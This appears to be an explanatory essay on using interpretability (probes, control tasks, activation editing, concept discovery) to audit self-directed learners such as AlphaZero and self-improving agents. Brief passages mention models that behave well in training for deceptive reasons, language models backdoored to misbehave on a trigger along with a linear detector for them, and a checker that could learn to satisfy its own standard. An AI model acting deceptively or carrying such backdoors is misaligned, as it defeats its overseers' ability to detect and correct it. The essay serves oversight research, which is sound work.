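# Using interpretability to oversee what self-directed AI systems learn

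## Self-directed learning systems and what people can inspect in them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a system's internal activity to find out what the system has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because of how people build neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, usually start as random numbers. Engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the outputs score better by some measure. Nobody writes the final weights, and nobody can tell what they do by looking at them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

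In ordinary training, people indirectly control what a system learns because they choose the data. A team that trains a program to recognise birds from labelled photographs can at least look at the photographs. A self-directed learning system chooses or generates a substantial part of the experience it learns from, for instance by playing against itself or exploring an environment. No person wrote or checked that part. Self-direction is a matter of degree, and most real systems have some of it.

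### Who decides what a system learns

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current AI "outsources" learning to human experts, and that a model learns essentially nothing once it is in use. They sketch a design for a fully self-directed learner, which would need three components.

System A learns from observation by predicting some parts of a stream of text, images or sound from other parts, as language models do in their first stage of training. It cannot work out which data it needs next. System B learns from action. It tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts, but it often needs enormous numbers of trials to learn something simple.

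System M, for "meta-control", connects the other two. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or (in a robot) energy level, rather than raw sights and sounds. In response, it opens and closes connections to control which inputs reach System A, what reward System B pursues, whether each system is learning or only running, and when to replay stored memories. For example, if a household robot's predictions about drawers kept failing, System M could have it practise on drawers until the errors fell.

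People do most of this work today. Dupoux and colleagues describe System M as currently "implemented through humans". People collect and filter the data, set the rewards and the order of the training stages, and watch the test scores. For example, engineers decide that a language model will go through a long phase of text prediction and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning (learning from reward).

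That labour is slow and expensive, but it also provides some oversight. An engineer who drops a dataset, or changes a reward because the model has learned an unwanted behaviour, has to look at what is going into the model. Once software makes these choices, no one has to look. In the proposal, people would write only the environments and a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole simulated lifetime. An outer search modelled on evolution would set System M and the starting states of Systems A and B. System M would stay fixed during the agent's life, which would give an auditor one stable object to examine. What Systems A and B learned under it would still depend on what the agent encountered.

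Dupoux and colleagues describe a tension between adaptability and controllability. The more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it stays with its intended objectives. They suggest that this may require explicit auditing mechanisms and the ability to intervene in System M or constrain it, but they do not specify how such an audit would work. They also expect internal reward signals to cause problems. Animals evolved drives such as play and exploration as stand-ins for reproductive success, and those drives sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm. An artificial learner that runs on similar stand-ins could go wrong in similar ways.

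They call the architecture a tentative blueprint and think fully autonomous, broad-scope learning is "probably decades away". *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a critique of how the field designs its benchmarks, accepts their diagnosis of current AI but argues that the same structural problem reappears in their own design and evaluation. Their forecast applies to the full system. Several existing systems already automate parts of System M's work, so an auditor could encounter them today.

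### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of a self-directed learning system. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it no knowledge of how to play each game beyond the rules. They did not give it human games, openings, or the information that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

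AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy p assigns a probability to every possible move. The value v estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. The search simulates continuations from the current position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that lead to positions of high value, and moves it has seldom tried. When the simulations end, the number of visits to each move is used to calculate a new set of move probabilities, π. Because π takes these continuations into account, it is usually a better guide than p.

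Training is a loop around these parts. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays both sides of a game, picking moves from π. At the end the rules supply the result z. The training procedure then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second pulls the network's policy towards what the search recommended, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network guides the next games, which become the next training data.

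After four hours of this, AlphaZero's chess rating passed that of Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, though it searched only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute the difference to AlphaZero's network, which directs the search to promising lines. Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess is therefore in the network's weights, which people can't read directly. Researchers have since found both familiar and unfamiliar chess concepts there.

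AlphaZero is self-directed in a narrow way. It generates every game it learns from, and its opponent improves as fast as it does, so the difficulty adjusts automatically. But it cannot choose to focus on endgames, for example. People fixed the goal, the shape of the network, the formula above and the amount of random variation in play.

### Further degrees of self-direction

Language models trained with reinforcement learning have more limited freedom. In the common form with verifiable rewards, people supply questions and correct answers. The model writes its own reasoning, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that the questions and answers still come from human experts, and they built a system that trains without human-supplied ones.

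Zhao and colleagues' model both proposes small programming tasks and tries to solve them. Each task gives two of three things, a program, its input and its output, and the solver must work out the third. A code executor runs programs to check whether the task is valid and whether the answer is right. The proposer is rewarded for tasks the solver can learn from. The solver tries each task several times. If its average success rate is 0 or 1, the proposer gets no reward; otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate. A task solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one solved in six of eight gives 0.25. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the largest rewards for tasks that the model rarely solves.

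This is a working example of part of System M, since the model sets its own curriculum. The system scored 1.8 points higher on average across coding and mathematics than earlier models trained on problems selected by people. Despite the "zero" in the name, the procedure starts from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of human text, and people chose the task types and the reward rule. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses the same division of roles, with a proposer that receives only a topic, such as arithmetic.

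Other systems keep the model's weights fixed and change the software around it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from a simple program that calls a language model. One part of the program solves tasks, and another part rewrites the whole program, including itself. The procedure tests each new version, stores it in an archive and selects archived versions to build on, with better performers more likely to be selected. Over many rounds the programs acquired features that nobody had put there, including persistent memory and a record of their own performance. Some improvements to the rewriting part, developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, also helped with grading mathematics. People still chose the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown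 self-accelerating improvement.

In those experiments the rewriting happens in rounds, with a test after each. Other agents change while they work, so an audit covers only the version that existed at the time. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while repairing software. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the Gödel Agent reads and rewrites its own running code.

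Ranking these systems on a single scale hides much of how they differ. AlphaZero generates all of its experience but cannot change its learning rule, whereas a hyperagent can rewrite most of its procedure but works on benchmarks that people picked. Several authors have still tried to rank them. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), Duan and colleagues grade systems by what they control, from the execution of a task up to the inherited mechanisms of improvement.

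It is useful for an auditor to ask what selects the system's experience, what judges the result, and where the resulting change is stored. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three places a change can go: the weights; the surrounding prompts, memory, skills and code; or the improvement procedure itself. They also require an outside evaluator that the system can neither read nor modify, because a checking step that approved changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving. In their survey of robotics, they found no system that yet improves its own improvement procedure in the full sense they define.

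### Layers, activations, directions and checkpoints

When learning changes a network's weights, an auditor has to work with the numbers the network computes. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the encoded input, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, until the network produces its output. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a version of AlphaZero with 20 such layers before the final policy and value branches. Each activation in these layers contains 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, or 256 for every square of the board.

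Suppose instead that an activation had only three numbers. A position with an exposed king produces (2, 1, 5), and one with a safe king produces (0.5, 0, 5). Take the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). To measure how far an activation points that way, multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results:

- exposed king: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0
- safe king: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0.3

If the result were high for exposed kings and low for safe ones across thousands of positions, a researcher could take the direction to represent "exposed king" and call it a concept vector. No single entry in the list represents the concept, and the third entry, although the largest, contributes nothing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) call it a strong assumption that networks encode concepts as directions, but note that a surprising amount of evidence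 supports it. They add that a search for directions may miss concepts a network stores in another form.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment of its training. McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps and saved a copy every thousand, giving about a thousand checkpoints. Using the same direction to compare checkpoints can be misleading, because training can move the same information to other entries in the list. If an early checkpoint turned the exposed-king position into (0.2, 0.1, 5), the direction would give 0.2, against 2.0 later on. The network may have come to register exposed kings somewhere in between, or it may already have registered them in other entries. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction for every layer and every checkpoint they examined.

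### What an auditor may receive

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the developer hands over.

| Material | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Testing behaviour on chosen inputs | Covers only the situations someone thought to try |
| Written reasoning | Reading the steps a language model writes before it answers | May leave out what produced the answer; AlphaZero writes none |
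| Recorded activations | Looking for known concepts and for new ones | Shows that information is present, not that the system uses it |
| Weights | Running the system on any input, changing its activations and watching what follows | Takes computing power and skilled staff |
| Checkpoints | Dating the appearance of a concept or habit | Misses whatever came and went between two saves |
| Training data | Tracing a behaviour back to its source | May no longer exist |

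Outputs are the easiest material to obtain, and most safety testing relies on them. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests work poorly on a model that behaves well in training for deceptive reasons, and that researchers should therefore inspect the model's internals. Written reasoning is only slightly harder to collect than outputs, and sometimes reveals problems immediately. When Zhao and colleagues ran their self-questioning procedure on a version of Meta's Llama model, they noticed occasional alarming passages of reasoning, which they named the "uh-oh moment". Nobody had designed a task to elicit these passages, and they were found because the model happened to reason in English and someone read it.

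Of the things an auditor can inspect, self-direction affects training data the most. A conventional model's data exists before training begins, and a developer can keep it, whereas AlphaZero's data is generated during training and then discarded. In McGrath and colleagues' set-up, the data store held only the latest million positions, while training drew about four billion positions from it, counting repeats (4,096 at each of a million steps). Unless someone decides beforehand to archive the games, an auditor who arrives after training cannot see what the network learned from. The checkpoints are a partial substitute, since each can play new games roughly like those it played during training.

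Hyperagents rewrite their own code, and an archive keeps each version as ordinary program text that a patient reader can follow line by line. But the language models inside Zhang and colleagues' agents were closed commercial models, so the experimenters could not examine the models' activations, and an outside auditor would have to get them from the models' owners.

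## Testing whether a system has learned a concept people already know

With recorded activations, an auditor can check whether a system has learned a concept that people already have a name for, such as the exposed king. But "the program has learned about exposed kings" could mean three things:

- Someone can tell from the activations alone whether a position contains an exposed king. The concept is then decodable.
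- The program uses the concept, so changing that part of the activations changes its moves in the way one would expect.
- The program applies the concept reliably, including in positions unlike the ones the auditor examined.

Showing that a chess program encodes a concept, uses it, and applies it correctly in unfamiliar positions requires separate evidence for each claim. A concept can be decodable but unused because, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. A program can also use a version of a concept that works only in familiar positions. For instance, it might respond to missing pawns in front of the king, which would work in ordinary games but fail when other pieces shelter the king.

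### Fitting a probe

To test whether a concept is decodable, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a labelled concept from activations. A full test has six steps.

1. Define the concept and label examples. An auditor might mark 10,000 chess positions as "exposed" or "safe", with equal numbers of each so that always guessing one answer scores only 50%.
2. Run the system on every position and record its activation at one layer.
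3. Fit the probe to most of the examples. A linear probe scores how far the activation h points along a direction w, whose entries are the probe's weights, and adds a constant b. Fitting adjusts w and b until the scores are high for exposed kings and low for safe ones.
4. Test the probe on positions it has not seen. Each of AlphaZero's activations has 16,384 numbers, which gives a probe plenty of room to memorise its examples.
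5. Repeat the procedure with controls, such as random labels, the raw board in place of the activations, or an untrained network.
6. Run a causal test: change the activations along w and observe whether the system's behaviour changes as predicted.

A successful linear probe also gives a candidate concept vector, w. The first five steps test only whether the concept is decodable, while the causal test checks whether the system uses it. To test reliability, the auditor has to repeat both tests on situations that differ from the original examples, since the held-back positions in step 4 usually come from the same collection of games as those examples.

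### Control tasks and selectivity

Suppose a probe identifies exposed kings with 85% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reaches 80% when fitted to random labels. The 85% is then weak evidence that the system has learned the concept, because this kind of probe can learn almost any labelling of these activations. A probe that scored 82% on the concept and 55% on random labels would be much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

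Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which is 5 points in the first case and 27 in the second. They tested whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, represent parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

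Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more powerful probe, with a middle layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were therefore almost equally accurate on parts of speech but differed widely in selectivity. When Hewitt and Liang cut the middle layer to ten units, accuracy on parts of speech hardly changed and selectivity rose to 16.6.

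A powerful probe is a problem because it may learn a concept that the network has not learned. AlphaZero's activations contain much of the information about where the pieces stand. A large enough probe could extract those locations and compute whether the king is exposed, even if AlphaZero never does. Hewitt and Liang point out that if an activation preserves all of the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Simple probes reduce this risk, but they can miss concepts that a network stores in a non-linear form.

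*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Activations that make each word easy to identify would help any probe memorise tags.

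Selectivity is therefore safer to use as one comparison among several than as a pass mark. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that can convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message has to cover both the probe and its mistakes, so the probe's complexity adds to the length.

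A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a language model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into the model at another point. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control addressed this by shuffling the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

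### Erasing and amplifying a direction

None of these controls can show that a system uses a concept. For that, researchers change the activation and observe what the system does. To erase the direction w from an activation h, they compute

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

where h · w is the score from step 3 without the constant, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the three-number example from the previous section, w was (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The exposed-king activation (2, 1, 5) scored 2.0 along it, so erasing the direction gives

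(2, 1, 5) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5)

which scores 0. The safe-king activation (0.5, 0, 5) becomes (0.32, −0.24, 5), which also scores 0. But the two results still differ, and a new probe with the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) would give them 1.0 and 0.4. One round of erasure may therefore leave some of the concept behind. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure, iterative nullspace projection, that fits and erases one probe after another for this reason.

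If the program stopped defending exposed kings after the erasure but otherwise played as before, that would be good evidence that it uses the concept. If all its play got worse, the erasure might have damaged other concepts. Unchanged play would not rule out that the program uses the concept, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may hold the same information in a second place.

Researchers can also amplify a direction. Adding 2w to the safe-king activation gives (1.7, 1.6, 5), which scores 2.3, higher than the real exposed king. If the program uses the concept, it should start to defend a king that is in no danger. Researchers can also copy the component along w from one position's activation into another's, a form of activation patching. In each case they should make the same change with a random direction of equal length, because any large disturbance can alter behaviour.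 Developers also edit activations in this way to correct systems, which is called steering.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good subject for probing because it never saw a human game, so any human concepts in its activations weren't copied from people. McGrath and colleagues tested for these concepts throughout its training.

They needed labels for a very large number of positions, so they defined each concept as a function a computer can calculate from the board. They took 93 such functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had already turned human ideas such as mobility, king safety and threats into formulas. They wrote another 116 themselves, including functions that check whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once or whether one side can capture the other's queen, and many that describe pawn structure.

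McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in an archive of human chess. For most concepts, they fitted linear probes to 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. A penalty on large weights pushed most of each probe's weights to zero, so the probe relied on a small part of the activation.

For concepts with a numerical value, each probe's score was its r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score was accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and 75% accuracy scores 0.5.

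The AlphaZero study used two controls. One trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concept values, to check that the method could not fit meaningless values equally well. The other trained probes to predict the concepts from the raw board instead of the network's activations. The board already determines whether, say, a queen can be captured, so later layers cannot add information about this and can only make it easier to read. Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board, which indicates that the network had partly calculated them. A simple count of one side's pieces was easy to predict from the board, so a successful probe for it would not show what AlphaZero had learned.

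#### Where the concepts appeared

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 from about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 layers. Probes for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move grew more accurate from layer to layer throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before any search begins.

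In well-trained versions of the network, probes for other concepts, namely threats and the difference in piece counts, did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. The network may discard this information after using it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe cannot read. In either case, an auditor who checked only the last layer could miss it.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probes' predictions differed most from Stockfish's evaluations. In 12 of them the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen because Stockfish's search will find it. AlphaZero's network apparently takes such captures into account directly.

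#### When they appeared

Many concepts became decodable over a short period early in the million training steps, and AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. To study how it played, McGrath and colleagues measured the probability the network gave each opening move. They also had former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author who had not yet seen their other results, look at 100 games from each of three matches between successive checkpoints.

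| Training steps | Concepts | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Differences in material begin to predict AlphaZero's value output; probes still predict Stockfish's evaluation poorly | All opening moves have similar probabilities; Kramnik finds a crude grasp of material |
| 32,000 | Many concepts start to become decodable; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the value output | Standard openings are spreading; Kramnik finds a solid grasp of material |
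| 64,000 | Probes predict Stockfish's evaluation well | Standard openings are established; Kramnik finds better judgement of king safety |
| 128,000 | Accuracy on Stockfish's evaluation levels off; the weights AlphaZero gives to pieces approach textbook values | Kramnik finds much better judgement of which attacks will succeed |

The network's openings changed abruptly. Before step 25,000, it gave the four standard replies to White's most popular first move a combined probability of about 20%, as it would if it chose at random among the 20 legal moves. By step 60,000, it gave them about 80%.

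AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, as human beginners do, but its openings developed differently from those in human chess history. It began by giving every opening move a similar chance and then narrowed its choices. In recorded human games, one first move dominated early on, and players' choices broadened over five centuries.

A second training run produced very similar results for the concepts, but AlphaZero's choice of moves varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave more than 85% probability to a pawn move, and the other two gave more than 88% to a knight move. An auditor could not predict which move a run would prefer just from knowing that the same concepts were present.

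#### What the AlphaZero study supports

The study is strong evidence that many human concepts can be decoded from a system that learned without human examples. In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues describe "many strong correspondences" between human concepts and AlphaZero's activations, but they make clear that their probes measure correlation. A probe for king safety might detect something that usually accompanies king safety, and testing it on new positions from the same archive would not reveal the mistake. The matching dates in the table have the same weakness, because many things improve together during training.

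The researchers did not run causal tests, which they say are hard to do in chess. Suppose a queen is under attack from a rook and shields its own king from that rook. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so a researcher cannot change whether the queen is threatened without also changing whether the king is in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in real play and make its output meaningless.

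The study used positions from the same human games throughout, so changes in a probe's score had to come from changes in AlphaZero. But a self-taught program can reach positions that human players avoid. The probes were not fitted or tested on those positions, so the study can't show how reliable they are there.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward. People supplied the puzzles, and the agent's own moves produced the rest of its experience. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent has no search procedure for trying out moves, so any planning must happen inside its network.

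The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two concepts. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept has five possible labels, which are up, down, left, right and never. The labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so they let it finish each puzzle and then worked backwards from its moves to label the squares.

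The researchers fitted linear probes to 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Each probe took only the agent's 32 activations for one square as input and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. As a control, they fitted probes to the raw board. Since "never" was the right answer for most squares, they used a score that counts all five answers equally. The probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than the controls.

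Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, a short but blocked route appeared first, and a longer, workable one then replaced it. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to refine a plan.

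#### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on these plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction that pointed along the long route to the activations at its start. A test succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

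They ran this test on 200 puzzles in which the agent could take either of two routes and 200 in which it could push a box along either of two routes. For comparison, they added random directions of similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
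| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions did better than the random directions in every comparison. However, the random directions' success rates for the agent's route varied widely between the five sets that Bush and colleagues tried, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some random changes must have diverted the agent fairly often. The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3, where random directions almost never worked. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan after the change, which suggests that the agent had replanned rather than stumbled onto the other route.

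Bush and colleagues found further support in copies of the agent saved after every million moves for the first 50 million. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the two concepts were well formed in its activations.

The evidence on reliability is thinner. Bush and colleagues show examples of the agent forming sensible plans in unfamiliar puzzles, including some with extra boxes and some in which walls appear or vanish during play, but these examples don't measure how often it succeeds. They also report evidence of planning in a second game and in a network of a different design, but say it is still an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

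### Standards for claims about known concepts

Barez and colleagues call for common standards in probing studies. They want researchers to report control-task results, use the simplest probe that works, show scores for all layers rather than only the best one, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data. They also want researchers to run a causal test, and to describe a decodable concept as present rather than used until they have done so.

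The survey separates three measures for causal tests, including necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers erase the concept. If a chess program solved 80% of exposed-king puzzles before the erasure and 20% after it, necessity would be 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when researchers keep only the part of the network under study and replace everything else with reference values.

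Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If the same erasure also lowered the program's score by 10 points on endgames and 5 on openings, specificity would be 60/(60 + 10 + 5) = 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the necessity and sufficiency scores with those for same-sized random parts of the network.

By these standards, the AlphaZero study does well on controls, layers and repetition but has no causal test. The Sokoban study has one, with random directions for comparison. Its main interventions added directions rather than erasing them, so they show that the plans can redirect the agent but are weaker evidence of whether it needs them.

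The survey's wider framework also includes tests of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, whether the findings hold across different inputs, and whether the explanation helps people predict what a system will do. Barez and colleagues admit that running all these tests takes a lot of resources and that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary.

Some uses of probes don't require a causal test. A monitor that raises an alarm when a model enters a dangerous state needs only to detect that state. The survey cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They built a simple linear detector from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, and it still separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. Barez and colleagues accept this use, but they advise against using probing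 results alone to judge whether a model is safe.

A failed probe does not prove that a concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues' probes of AlphaZero did poorly on several concepts that involve counting pawns, such as the number on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. AlphaZero may not represent these concepts, but the probing method may also be the reason. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may need many non-zero weights to count them, and the researchers used a penalty that discourages non-zero weights.

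## Finding concepts that people did not have

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined and labelled. This seriously limits its use on self-directed learning systems, which may learn things that no person knows. There was a hint of this when AlphaGo, a Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators.

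A surprising move doesn't show what general idea lay behind it, or whether there was one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a way to search AlphaZero's activations for such ideas without human labels, then tried to teach what they found to chess grandmasters. The peer-reviewed version of their study is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

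They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like most probing studies, theirs assumes that the network represents a concept as a direction, so they search for a vector v.

### Comparing the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected

AlphaZero's search ends with one preferred line of play and many others that it visited less often or valued less. Schut and colleagues use this ranking in place of labels. If a concept is the reason for a plan, it should be more strongly present in positions along the preferred line than in those along a rejected one.

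Let z⁺ₜ be the activation at one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. For each concept, the method solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, ignoring minus signs, and T is the length of the line. Minimising this sum tends to set most entries to zero, as the penalty on the AlphaZero probes did.

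Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and AlphaZero had compared two lines of two moves each.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| After move 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |

The vector (0.5, 0) separates the two lines after each move, giving the preferred line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the rejected line 0.5 both times. The vector (0.6, 0.4) also separates them, but its entries add up to 1 rather than 0.5, so the method favours (0.5, 0). The second number in the activation does not reliably indicate the plan, since it is lower on the preferred line than on the rejected line after the first move and higher after the second.

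Taken literally, the printed formula would always return the vector (0, 0), which gives every position a score of 0. That satisfies the constraint because 0 ≥ 0, and no vector has a smaller sum. The usual remedy is a margin, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher, which makes (0.5, 0) the solution to the example. The preprint's appendix repeats the formula without giving a margin or a rule that fixes the length of v. Schut and colleagues did obtain useful vectors, so their software presumably imposed some such condition, but anyone repeating the study would have to guess it.

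Some plans work by preventing something. For example, AlphaZero may choose a line because it avoids losing a piece. The researchers reverse the inequality for these plans. They also ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

Many vectors would separate a single pair of lines by accident, because the pair provides only a handful of constraints and each activation has thousands of numbers. The researchers therefore add rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one after the first move, the second move and so on. Each extra line rules out more of these accidental vectors and makes it less likely that the remaining one mixes several concepts.

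### Choosing positions and layers

Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, since these were more likely to be unfamiliar to people. They compared two versions of AlphaZero whose chess ratings differed by 75 points, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions chose different moves as best.

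To choose layers, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the set. In layer 19, the last of the main layers, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy branch, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards had almost the same rank in both cases (728 and 730), so they concluded that the difference was not due to AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

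They call rank an informal proxy for the number of concepts. It is a loose one, because a direction adds to the rank even if the games barely use it. The totals also don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap. The comparison is a sensible way to pick a layer, but it isn't evidence that any particular concept is new.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The search produces many vectors, including some that fit only one position and others that match ideas people already have. Schut and colleagues apply two filters to the vectors.

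The first asks whether another network can learn the concept:

1. Find prototypes, which are positions where the concept vector satisfies the same constraints as in the original search.
2. Choose a student that can play chess but doesn't know the concept. The researchers used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions.
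3. Train the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test how often the two agree on prototypes that the student has not seen.

The student is trained only on the positions that the vector picked out and AlphaZero's move probabilities for them, and never receives the vector itself. Training reduces the sum of KL(πₜ, πₛ) over these positions, where πₜ and πₛ are the teacher's and student's move probabilities and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

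Schut and colleagues report that requiring less than 20% agreement removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students learned the remaining concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on unseen prototypes as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weak one, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. However, students trained on prototypes did better even on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may be better lessons in general, in which case part of the gain has little to do with the specific concept.

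The test also measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than good play, so a consistent bad habit could pass it. That might be useful to an auditor, since an audit should find bad habits, but it means that a teachable concept isn't necessarily correct.

The second filter compares how well AlphaZero's games and human games can account for the vector. The researchers extract k basic directions from each set of activations, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. They then rebuild v as closely as possible from each set and subtract one error from the other:

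novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The u's are the basic directions, and the method chooses the multipliers β and γ to make each error as small as possible. A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better.

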